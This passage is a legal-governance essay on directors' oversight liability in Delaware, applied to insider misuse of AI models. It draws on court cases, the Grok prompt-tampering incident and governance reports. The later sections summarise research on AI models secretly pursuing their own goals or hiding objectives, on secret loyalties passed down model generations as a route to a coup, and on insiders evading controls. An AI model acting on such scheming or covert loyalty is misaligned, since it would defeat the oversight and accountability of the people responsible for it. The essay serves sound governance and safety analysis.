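The engineer, however, is an insider. The company hired the engineer, granted access to the model and could have recorded how it was used. Glasscock doubted the connection between the board and harm caused by "malicious third parties", but that doubt is weaker when the company employed the criminal and supplied the tool. Chandler, in dismissing the Citigroup suit, had also distinguished supervising employees for fraud from managing business risk. Neither judge was deciding a case about an employee who robs others with the company's own product, so a court could rule either way.

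Directors can face an oversight claim even when the misconduct brings the company no profit. eXp's agents were assaulting their colleagues for their own purposes, and they were not employees. The company's losses came from lawsuits and publicity. McCormick still allowed the ignored-warning claim, because the board had allegedly known about the assaults and done almost nothing. But the defendants had not disputed that the assaults were a central compliance risk. Directors of an AI company would surely dispute that misuse of a model is such a risk, especially if no statute dealt with it.

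The comparison with hacking becomes much weaker once the company's leaders know about the thefts. If the engineer's manager reports them to the head of security, the McDonald's ruling requires the head of security to deal with the problem or report it. A chief executive who learns of the thefts and hides them from the board to protect a star engineer would be in much the same position as Sanford. Directors who learn of them can protect themselves by cutting off the engineer's access, finding out who else was involved and commissioning an investigation that does not report to the people under suspicion. If they let the thefts continue because the engineer is valuable, they risk an ignored-warning claim and, if the company profits from the crimes, a lawbreaking claim like the one against Massey's directors.

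Not all misuse calls for such a response. In 2024 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over three Skechers executives who had used the shoe company's jets for at least 52 personal trips in three years. A board committee had asked managers to draft a policy on the flights and never received one. Weinstein and colleagues report that the court did not infer bad faith, because the problem involved a few people and two aircraft and cost little by the company's standards. The court added that some risks are so large that the only right response is to act. An executive who runs a private business on the company's model may be closer to the Skechers case, while one who uses it to break into other people's computers is not. An executive who quietly removes a model's safeguards for personal use, but has not yet harmed anyone, falls between the two. A board that knew about this would struggle to argue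 that the risk was trivial, even if the losses so far might be.

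## 2024 to 2026: a trial, a stricter reading of red flags, and what suits achieve

Most boards that learn of a problem leave managers to fix it, and the managers partly succeed. Directors in this position are fairly safe from liability under the Delaware Court of Chancery's rulings on TransUnion in 2024 and Boeing in 2026. Between the two rulings, Meta's directors went to trial over a much more serious accusation and settled on the second day.

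### The wrong font size at TransUnion

In January 2017 TransUnion, one of the three large US credit-reporting companies, settled with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. It paid a $3 million penalty, set aside $13.9 million for customers and agreed to change how it sold credit scores. It had to tell customers, under a heading twice the size of the surrounding text, that lenders were unlikely to use the score it sold. It also had to have customers tick a box before it could enrol them in a subscription that billed them until they cancelled.

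TransUnion took these subscription offers off its own website but delayed some other changes. Its outside lawyer, who had once worked in enforcement at the Bureau, advised that it could wait until the Bureau said it had no objection to the company's compliance plan. The Bureau never said so, and in May 2019 it told TransUnion that the company seemed to be violating the settlement. It sued in April 2022. The heading was in 19.63-point type instead of the required 24-point, and the notice said that lenders "may not" use the score. TransUnion had also left the tick box out of offers on other companies' websites.

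Stockholders alleged that the board had let the violations continue because compliance was costing the company revenue. The Court of Chancery dismissed their suit in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation* (2024). It accepted that TransUnion should ideally have acted sooner and might have profited from the delay. But managers had told the directors about the Bureau's letters and demands and the company's response. The general counsel had also passed on the outside lawyer's advice at least five times. Directors may rely in good faith on an expert's advice even if it turns out to be wrong.

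The court placed oversight claims on a spectrum. At the extreme end, directors deliberately have the company break the law for profit, as Massey's allegedly did. The other claims concern boards that knowingly have no reporting system, or that have one but consciously ignore the serious violations it reveals. A sincere effort to comply, even a slow or incomplete one, defeats all of these claims. The court saw a "vast difference" between a flawed effort and a conscious disregard of duty, and an "even wider gulph between imperfect compliance and purposeful lawbreaking".

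The court also refused to treat the lawbreaking claim as separate from the oversight duty. Robert Rhee, in *A Theory of Corporate Bad Faith* (2026) on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, instead lists knowing violation of law and failure of oversight as distinct forms of bad faith. The disagreement made no difference in the TransUnion case because the directors had tried to comply. It could matter if an AI company's directors themselves approved an illegal use of its model, because a stockholder would then have a strong case even without a failure of oversight.

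TransUnion's violations were also minor. The dispute was about the size of a heading, which makes a slow response easier to forgive. The court contrasted these violations with those in earlier cases, including a 2023 ruling that let a claim proceed against Walmart directors who had allegedly kept the company's opioid business unchanged despite the threat of a criminal indictment.

### Meta's two days in court

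Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, secretly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and used it to target messages for clients, including Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The scandal led the Federal Trade Commission to fine Facebook a record $5 billion. Stockholders of the company, now called Meta, sued Mark Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers. They sought $8 billion, according to Tom Hals of Reuters.

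The stockholders alleged that the directors had let Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, run an illegal data-harvesting enterprise. They also accused Zuckerberg of trading on inside information. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that they accused the board of agreeing to the $5 billion fine to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied all the allegations, saying that Facebook had robust protections for users' data and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived it.

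Few oversight suits get past a motion to dismiss, but the Meta shareholder suit went on for seven years. PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures* reports that the stockholders obtained more than 1.7 million documents and that lawyers questioned 27 witnesses before trial. The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and was scheduled to last eight days, but the two sides announced a settlement on the second day, before Zuckerberg had testified.

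They did not disclose the amount, $190 million, until November. It came from the insurance that covered Meta's directors and officers, and was about 2.4 percent of what the stockholders had sought. The stockholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30 percent of it plus $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta with about $128 million. The board also agreed to new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection. The court had approved the settlement by April 2026.

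Both sides had good reasons to avoid a verdict. The stockholders might have recovered nothing. The defendants risked a finding of bad faith, and insurance might not have covered deliberate wrongdoing. Because the case settled, no judge decided what a board must do when its most powerful executives are accused of misusing the company's main asset. Directors of AI developers such as Meta could face that question.

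### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX that had just reached 15,000 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the space for an unused exit. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the plane landed safely.

Investigators found that the plug had no bolts. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To replace them, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had to remove four bolts and open the plug. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. The workers replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. They did not have anyone inspect the work, and they made no record of removing anything.

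The FAA grounded 171 planes, limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month, and found 97 alleged violations in an audit. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement that resolved the criminal charge over the 2018 and 2019 crashes. A new agreement in May 2025 required Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the victims' families.

Pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued twenty-five current and former directors and officers. They had some grounds for optimism because the case involved another 737 MAX and the same judge, Morgan Zurn, who had let the suit over the crashes proceed in 2021. But since then, the board had begun discussing safety at every meeting. Its Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times in the two and a half years to July 2024, and its audit committee received a report on compliance risks every year. The reporting system was supposed to alert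 directors to serious incidents within 24 hours where practicable, and the safety committee met within a day of the blowout.

The stockholders therefore relied on an ignored-warning claim. Their complaint devoted ninety-five pages to reports that the board and its committees had received over three years, and they said the list was incomplete. They argued that nearly every update about manufacturing risks was a red flag. On 13 August 2026, Zurn agreed with the defendants' lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is" and dismissed the case.

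### What makes a warning a red flag

Zurn drew on earlier decisions to explain when a stockholder can call a warning a red flag:

- The warning must signal that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm.
- It must have reached the directors in a form that a careful observer would notice.
- It must call for action so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.
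- It must point to misconduct similar to whatever caused the later harm.

Many of the reports described business risks. The directors knew that Boeing had an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, that suppliers were sending defective parts, and that workers sometimes did jobs out of sequence. These problems could lead to mistakes, and inexperience probably contributed to this one. But none of them was illegal, and Zurn suggested that such reports may simply show that a reporting system is working.

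The warnings that best matched the accident were about records. FAA rules required Boeing to record the removal of parts, which workers at Renton had not done. In 2022 and 2023 the directors read that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. To connect these notices to removal records, the stockholders pointed to a later plea agreement that mentioned numerous FAA actions over Boeing's policy on removals. Zurn rejected the connection because the complaint did not show that the directors had known what the notices were about.

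The most uncomfortable result of the ruling is that a director who hears that a regulator has opened formal proceedings may be safer from suit by not asking what they concern, even though asking would be easy. The best answer to this objection is that liability requires a sustained failure, and failing to ask one question falls far short of that. A board that habitually didn't ask would be harder to defend.

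Boeing's directors also knew that employees were certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, which the company called a stamping problem. According to the 2023 report, noncompliance had been steady since 2021 and the company's efforts had not yet produced "meaningful improvement". Although that sounds like a continuing violation that the board knew about and did not stop, Zurn saw a risk that management was "iteratively addressing". The same reports described an investigation of the causes, mandatory training, simpler instructions and better tracking, and they did not indicate that the board itself needed to act.

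Other warnings had too little to do with the accident. The directors had read about debris left inside planes, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, and alleged retaliation against the employees who do safety work on the FAA's behalf, but the complaint did not suggest that any of these had contributed to the blowout. The complaint also alleged retaliation against individual whistleblowers, but not that the board had known about it, so Zurn set those allegations aside. She concluded that the stockholders had at best identified yellow flags.

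They also brought a lawbreaking claim, alleging that the board had approved production targets Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Zurn thought they argued it "half-heartedly". They did not claim that the targets themselves broke any law, and their own complaint showed Boeing delaying production increases when defects or regulators required it, whereas Massey's managers had allegedly treated their regulator as an enemy. In December 2022, for example, Boeing's managers had rated staffing, quality, supplies and the state of the factories as risks to the schedule, and had delayed a target by several months.

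A federal court in Virginia had already allowed claims alleging that the directors misled investors about safety. Zurn held that this ruling did not establish bad faith under Delaware law. The federal order gave no reasoning, and it concerned the company's statements about its oversight rather than the oversight itself. The claims against the officers also failed, because the board was impartial enough to decide whether to sue them.

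*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Zurn's approach with McCormick's 2025 decision on Regions Bank. McCormick accepted a disgruntled former executive's complaint as a red flag, and held that several weaker warnings could add up to one. The bank's directors did end an illegal practice, but they took a year and a half, allegedly so that the bank could first find a way to replace the revenue. McCormick inferred bad faith from the delay.

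The delay is easy to distinguish from Boeing's, because nothing in Boeing's records suggested that the board had tolerated bad stamping for the money. The two judges' treatment of weak warnings is harder to reconcile. Zurn sorted the warnings into groups and found something lacking in each. A judge who considered them together might have noticed that an inexperienced workforce was constantly repairing defective fuselages and keeping unreliable records of the work, which is roughly how the door plug lost its bolts. Neither ruling binds the other judge, though Zurn had joined the Delaware Supreme Court two weeks before she issued hers.

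### Full files and empty ones

Boeing's directors won largely because they had been willing to read so much. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, recommend clear duties for each committee and records of how the company followed up on problems. Their firm represented Boeing and its directors, so they have an interest in the matter, but the opinion supports their advice. Jim Beha, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026), observed that all the evidence Zurn highlighted had come from the stockholders' request for company records. Records that a board keeps before anyone sues can therefore serve as its defence.

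One objection is that this rewards paperwork. Managers can attach a plan to every bad number, and directors can accept it without asking whether the last plan worked. Directors can also miss important information in a long report. Boeing's directors received reports on almost every kind of manufacturing risk, and the company still delivered a plane with four bolts missing.

The usual reply is that directors are liable for bad faith, not for poor results. Zurn also warned that the stockholders' theory could turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Directors who expected a court to use their reports against them would ask for fewer, and the public would be no safer. This reply is convincing for directors who read the reports and press managers about them, but weaker for directors who merely file them, because the two boards' minutes may look much the same.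 Courts have some ways to tell them apart. Kandi's audit committee met too briefly to have done its work, and eXp's response to reports of assault was so feeble that it counted against the directors.

A board that receives no reports cannot use Boeing's defence, and Blue Bell's directors were in that position. The suit against them, which the Delaware Supreme Court revived in 2019, went to trial in February 2026, more than ten years after the listeria outbreak. Meta's trial started earlier, but Blue Bell's seems to be the first oversight trial to finish. Jack Marchand, the stockholder who brought the suit, died in 2022. A committee appointed by the company investigated his claims and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, returned the case to his estate in 2024.

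The trial judge, Nathan Cook, repeatedly asked Blue Bell's leaders about gaps in how they had communicated food-safety concerns, including some raised by the US Army, an important customer. At closing arguments on 28 July, he asked whether a system based on "loose, unwritten expectations", which let managers choose what to report, could satisfy the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling. James Yoch, the defendants' lawyer, replied that food-safety information had reached the board. He also argued that even an utter failure of oversight would not make the directors liable unless they had known they were failing in their duty.

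Yoch's second argument follows from the AmSouth decision, but it could make no-system claims very hard to win. Directors who never thought about a risk could say that they never knew they were neglecting it. Before trial, a judge can infer that knowledge from the lack of any system, but after trial the judge has heard the directors' explanations and may believe them. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, even though the court had seemed skeptical of their testimony. Cook had not ruled by mid-August.

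Under the Boeing ruling, regular reports on internal use look like an easy way for an AI developer to protect its directors. Suppose a board committee sees a summary of the usage logs every quarter, with a note of anything suspicious and what managers did about it. If an engineer evades these controls and uses a model to steal, the directors can show that they had a system and paid attention to it. Their defense would be much weaker if one of the summaries had included a warning that a named engineer was breaking into banks, because that warning would be specific, plainly about a crime, and closely matched to the harm.

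### What the settlements bought

The largest recent settlement involved Alphabet, Google's parent company and another developer of frontier models. In 2021, stockholders sued its leaders, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for exposing the company to antitrust liability. The two sides agreed to settle in May 2025. *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (The D&O Diary, 2025) described the settlement as apparently one of the largest ever in a derivative suit.

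Alphabet, however, is to spend the $500 million itself, over ten years, on rebuilding its compliance structure, and nobody is paying the company that sum. The cost is about $50 million a year, against 2024 revenue of about $350 billion, and some of it may go on things Alphabet would have had to buy anyway. AppleInsider's *Google commits $500 million to settle shareholder lawsuit* (2025) reported that the stockholders' lawyers planned to seek up to $80 million on top. Google denied any wrongdoing.

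Alphabet's governance changes may matter more than the spending. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a separate board committee would take over risk and compliance from the audit committee, and that a new committee of senior vice presidents would deal with regulatory problems. According to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025), a federal court in California entered judgment in October 2025 and kept the power to enforce the agreement. In *Google's $500M compliance overhaul may fall short amid antitrust fallout*, Compliance Week doubted that the plan went far enough, given that Google had recently lost two antitrust cases.

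Insurers paid Meta's settlement, as they did Boeing's in 2021, and the directors paid nothing personally. Companies generally buy this insurance for their directors, so stockholders bear part of the cost of their own compensation. Insurance also affects which cases reach a judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) points out that insurers have funded settlements for many companies, while Blue Bell's cover was "skimpy". Blue Bell's directors, who are closest to a verdict, may therefore have gone to trial partly because they had too little insurance to settle.

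Even well-insured directors can lose years to a lawsuit, have their private emails read by opposing lawyers and be forced to testify in public. Once a case gets past dismissal, these burdens fall on careful and careless directors alike, which makes them a crude deterrent. Their deterrent effect also depends on how likely a suit is to get that far, and the Boeing ruling makes that less likely for any board with good minutes.

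There is little direct evidence that suits make companies more law-abiding. Boeing offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Its directors were much better informed after the reforms that followed the crashes, yet the FAA's audit after the blowout found 97 alleged violations when those reforms had been in place for about two years. Boeing might have been worse without them, and regulators and prosecutors were demanding changes at the same time, so the effect of the stockholders' suit cannot be isolated. The reforms clearly improved the directors' legal position, but it is much less clear whether they made the planes safer.

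### Has the duty grown too large?

Some lawyers and judges think the oversight duty now does companies more harm than good. Yehonatan Shiman's *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, opens with Meta's trial, perhaps the first of an oversight claim involving a director of a public company. Two years earlier, Vice Chancellor Will of the Court of Chancery had complained about suits "reflexively filed" whenever a government announces an investigation or a company agrees to a large settlement. Hogan Lovells' *Clem v. Skinner* recounts her warning that these suits drain the companies they are supposed to help and could weaken the business judgment rule.

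Defenders of the duty care less about the damages than about what boards do to avoid being sued. Hillary Sale, in the title of a post on the same blog, calls one such effect "information forcing". A board that might be liable for having no reporting system has reason to demand reports, and managers who must report have reason to find out what is happening. Beha told Bloomberg Law that any board that even discusses its safety risks has already done more than Blue Bell's allegedly did. If he is right, the duty does most of its good at companies that never appear in a reported case.

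This makes its value hard to measure, and even basic figures are scarce. Yim and colleagues say that courts used to dismiss oversight claims almost every time and have let more of them proceed in recent years, but they give no count. Even a count showing that more claims survived would not show why. Boards could have become worse, judges more lenient, or stockholders better at using company records.

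The critics have a better case against ignored-warning claims than against the requirement to have a reporting system. Any large company's files contain warnings, and after a disaster a lawyer can usually find some that seem to have predicted it. Defending against such a suit is expensive even if the directors did their job. A reporting system costs little compared with the harm it might reveal, and directors can set one up without knowing which disaster is coming. Charles Elson, a retired law professor who served on a Blue Bell committee that investigated the claims, said that boards had feared after 2019 that they would need a significant response to "every tiny red flag". The Boeing ruling should ease that fear, but it doesn't excuse a board that never asked for reports.

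## 2023 to 2026: how insider misuse became a known risk at AI companies

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary promises to the White House. One was to invest in safeguards against insider threats to their unreleased models. The main worry was theft. An employee with access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, could copy and sell them.

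Misuse is harder to guard against than theft because the model stays where it is and the person using or altering it may be authorized to log in. Misuse also took longer to attract attention.

General industry discussion of insider misuse is too vague to be a red flag, so it does little to support a claim that directors ignored warnings. It gives more support to a claim that they had no oversight system, because the better known a danger is, the harder it is to believe that directors who were trying to do their job never asked about it.

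### The change to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The prompt is a set of instructions that Grok receives with each user's message, so a few words there can affect all its answers. After the change, Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa, even to people who had asked about something else.

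xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, called this an "unauthorized modification" that made Grok give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. xAI also admitted that whoever did it had got around its normal review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. Newsday attributed the change to an employee. The company named nobody, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

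It was the second such incident in three months. According to The Decoder, xAI had blamed a change in February on someone who used to work at OpenAI. After the second incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews so that no employee could change the prompts alone, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

This account of the cause comes from xAI itself, and a company embarrassed by its product has an obvious reason to blame a rogue employee rather than management. The statement also gave no motive for the tampering. The tampering itself is well documented, but who did it and why is not.

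A Delaware judge would probably consider an oversight suit over these incidents alone weak. The harm was mostly embarrassment, it is unclear whether anyone broke a law, and the company announced reforms within two days. A third incident would look worse for directors who knew about the first two, because they would have had warnings about their own company that closely matched the later harm, much as Boeing's directors had after the Lion Air crash.

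For directors of other AI companies, the Grok incident was news about a competitor, and no more a red flag than the public signs of trouble in the Citigroup case. But after May 2025 it became difficult to argue that tampering by an insider was far-fetched. Users noticed the change to Grok at once because it was so clumsy. A subtler change that favoured a politician or a business partner might have lasted much longer.

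### Incidents that are not insider misuse

Some other incidents from 2025 and 2026 look similar but should be kept separate. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to the models through those platforms.

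According to a summary on the investing site Webull, apparently of the same company report, Anthropic fixed the problem, found no evidence of misuse, and acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The people involved were contractors, but that would not necessarily protect a board, since the eXp suit was also about contractors. The episode shows boards that a company can have a strict access rule and wrongly believe for eleven months that it is following it.

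The report also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release. Because customers will not have access to such a model, only insiders or thieves could misuse it.

In October 2026 OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers who had allegedly given confidential company information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, citing the Wall Street Journal). If so, they leaked company secrets but did not misuse a model. Companies have good reasons to protect their secrets, but such firings could still affect what a board hears about misuse, because an engineer who suspects an executive may decide that it is safer to tell no one.

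AI agents also sometimes do harmful things that no person asked for. This is closer to a product defect than to an employee's crime, and the evidence is different because there may be no human intent to prove. The two can overlap when an employee gives an agent a vague or reckless instruction. But a board that receives reports only on misbehaving agents may learn nothing about a person using an obedient one to commit fraud.

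### Warnings from researchers

In April 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a warning about AI companies' internal use of their own models. The paper begins with the companies' incentives. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company may get the most value from a very capable model by having it do AI research. That helps the company build a better model, which does the research faster, and the leading company pulls further ahead. At some point it may prefer to keep its best models to itself, and outsiders would then know least about the most powerful models.

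Stix and colleagues describe two dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could get into a company's research, including its safety research, and gain resources there without anyone noticing. Or a company could gain so much power through its internal models that it threatens democratic institutions before the public knows what it has. The second danger is fairly close to an executive misusing a model for personal power. But the report expressly excludes ordinary misuse, so it is a poor source for what a board should know about an engineer who uses a model to rob banks.

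They acknowledged that their evidence was thin. They cited Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and several chief executives' predictions of much more capable systems within a few years. But they found no public evidence either way on whether companies were using internal models with few checks. Some of what they expected has since happened. Anthropic's models now write a large share of its code and do more and more of its research, and Model 2 is an example of a model kept for internal use.

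Stix and colleagues asked companies for five things:

- Extend their safety policies to internal use, and test models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own) before staff start using them.
- Decide who may use the most advanced internal models and under what conditions, with access depending on need.
- Create two bodies to supervise internal use, one to oversee decisions and the other to enforce the rules.
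- Share information about internal models with selected staff and government agencies.
- Plan with governments for emergencies that get past all this.

The rules on access would do the most to limit insider misuse. Stix and colleagues had looked at how other industries handle dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, and repeatedly found limits on internal access. A laboratory that holds anthrax, for example, restricts which staff can handle it, even if all of them passed a background check when they were hired.

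*AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, argued that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. One route is to give a model a secret loyalty, so that it covertly serves a particular person. Officials or foreign spies might do this, but Forethought considered the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until it reached the systems that armed forces rely on.

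Each step in this scenario could fail. Some human staff might remain, a rival company's model might catch the problem, or the army might not buy the system. But a board has reason to worry about the first step even if it thinks the coup is far-fetched. The case against eXp's directors depended on people who had spoken up, and there may be nobody to do so if AI systems that answer only to the chief executive do most of a company's work.

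Forethought recommends that AI projects make and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share access to the most advanced systems among several independent groups. A chief executive would have to agree to most of these measures, and the directors are among the few people who could insist on them.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues' 2026 position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists an executive at an AI company as one possible beneficiary of a model's secret loyalty. Researchers have already trained such loyalties into models that anyone can download, and auditors who could see only the models' answers failed to detect them. Kwon and colleagues also cite a model in public use that regularly looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

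Together, the two findings are good evidence that a secret loyalty is possible and that the easiest kind of audit can miss it. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, and neither shows that an insider has corrupted a commercial model. In the experiments, researchers planted the loyalties deliberately to see whether it could be done. The model that looked up one person's opinions is more worrying because real customers were using it, but a model might pick up that habit without anyone intending it.

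Kwon and colleagues see grounds for optimism about detecting a model that has been made loyal to someone, because investigators can look for signs that it favours a particular person. That is easier than looking for any goal a model might have developed by accident. They mostly ask for research, and the priorities in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* include building safe examples to study and measuring how well existing defences work. They also distinguish secret loyalties from open ones, such as published instructions telling a model to promote its company's products, because customers and regulators can object only to loyalties they know about.

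These works, like the general cyberattack briefing at SolarWinds, would not be red flags, because they describe what could happen at some company. If a company's own safety team told the board that it had found signs of such a loyalty in the company's model, that report would be a red flag.

The research also gives honest directors a partial defence. If good auditors can miss a secret loyalty, a board that commissioned a serious audit and got a clean result has not acted in bad faith, even if the model later turns out to be corrupt. A board that never commissioned an audit would have to explain why it thought it didn't need one.

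### What the companies' own policies cover

Directors will find it harder to say they never read their company's own safety policy than to say they never read a conference paper. Since an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they identify and control catastrophic risks from their models. Laws in California and the EU now refer to such frameworks.

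*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria were deliberately demanding, and AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop these practices.

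The frameworks divide safeguards into two categories that fit insider misuse poorly. Containment measures are meant to keep a model from being stolen or from copying itself out of the company. Deployment measures, such as filters and usage monitoring, are mainly meant to stop users from doing harm with a released model. Both could fail to cover an employee who has permission to use an unreleased model and uses it to commit a crime.

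Some containment measures would help against insider misuse anyway. At its highest risk level, Meta would limit access to "a small number of experts". Anthropic has measures for its workforce and compartmentalisation, which keeps people out of systems they do not need. Google DeepMind warns that unrestricted access to its most capable models could help someone build even more powerful ones. A company that gives few people access has fewer potential culprits and a usage log that is easier to check.

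xAI's framework was among the weakest on this point, even though xAI had the best reason to take it seriously. It released the final version in August 2025, three months after the change to Grok's prompt. On containment, the framework says only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards", for which Stelling and colleagues gave it zero. It did better on whistleblowing, with a score of 75 percent for promising to protect staff who report breaches.

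Whistleblowing rules matter because a colleague may notice misuse before any monitoring system does. Anthropic scored 90 percent for its rules. Its staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to a senior officer, and can report that officer to the directors. A board needs this second route when the suspect is an executive, but Anthropic promised it only for reports about that officer, not about the chief executive. OpenAI scored 25 percent because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate.

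Stelling and colleagues judged what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A company may also have strict internal controls that it leaves out of its framework, perhaps to avoid helping people get around them. In a separate risk report, Anthropic lists measures to protect its model weights and several kinds of monitoring of internal use, including monitoring of how its staff use its coding tool.

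In a lawsuit, a detailed framework could help either side. If the company followed it, the directors have good evidence of an oversight system. If the directors knew that managers were ignoring it, plaintiffs can use it to show what the directors had agreed should happen. A company that describes misuse of its models as potentially catastrophic would also have difficulty arguing that the subject was too minor for its board, though it could still argue that it meant misuse by outsiders.

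### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Delaware public benefit corporation with what it calls a "novel" governance structure, including a trust that can choose most of the directors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

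Nolan quotes a warning from the filing that, because Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. Anthropic also says in the filing that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

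These passages concern misbehaving models, not dishonest staff. Nolan also quotes warnings about human misuse, but these concern "bad actors" who use AI for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. Another warning is that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, which falls well short of admitting that someone at Anthropic might gain that power.

According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on its model Claude. If managers see less of what is happening, the directors who depend on them will too. An employee's misuse might then go unnoticed among millions of ordinary actions by the company's own AI.

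A majority of a company's directors must sign a registration statement, so they cannot easily claim that they did not know its contents. Clovis's directors had also signed a prospectus, but theirs contained a false figure, whereas a risk factor is a warning. Lawyers write risk factors so that investors cannot complain later that nobody warned them, so they include almost anything that might go wrong. A risk factor alone is therefore a poor red flag, but it is better evidence that the directors thought a subject important enough to need a reporting system.

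In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the filing said too little and that the company was playing down the danger to look like a normal business. Nolan, by contrast, called its disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company planning to go public. Both could be right, because few normal businesses mention human extinction, and a filing that does can still understate the danger.

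Nolan also reports a warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. That problem is broader than directors' insurance, but stockholders of an AI company might not be able to count on insurers to fund a settlement after a disaster.

### Which boards have a committee

The first failing Strine identified at Blue Bell was that it had no board committee for its central safety risk. Stelling and colleagues report that only three of the twelve AI companies have oversight by a board-level risk committee, but their own scores suggest that even this count is too high.

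They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent. A score of 90 means a framework covers the criterion excellently and in detail, while 25 means it covers only part of the criterion and gives little information. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90. Anthropic scored 25 because its board approved the safety policy and received reports under it but had no designated risk committee. The other nine scored 10 or less.

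OpenAI's framework is the more informative of the two. It says that the board's Safety and Security Committee can review management's decisions and require reports, and that the board can reverse a decision. But the power to require reports is useful only to directors who know what to ask for. A rule requiring managers to report any serious misuse of an internal model would not depend on directors knowing what to ask.

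Anthropic's low score may understate its oversight. Under its framework, reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards went to the whole board and to the company's trust, and a full board can do a committee's job. But the directors would not necessarily learn from those reports who had been using a model.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored. Google DeepMind's framework mentioned only "appropriate corporate governance bodies", but DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, promised in its antitrust settlement to create a risk and compliance committee. That committee will help with insider misuse only if someone puts the subject on its agenda.

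The frameworks described few people below the board whose job was to check on management. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI has an internal safety group that advises its leaders, but they can decide without it. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail. At most of the companies, the chief executive kept considerable discretion over whether to go ahead with a model.

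This suggests that the weakest point in board oversight is access to independent information, more than the number of committees. A committee that hears only from the chief executive's team may be enough to defeat a claim that the board had no oversight system, but it would struggle to discover misuse by the chief executive.

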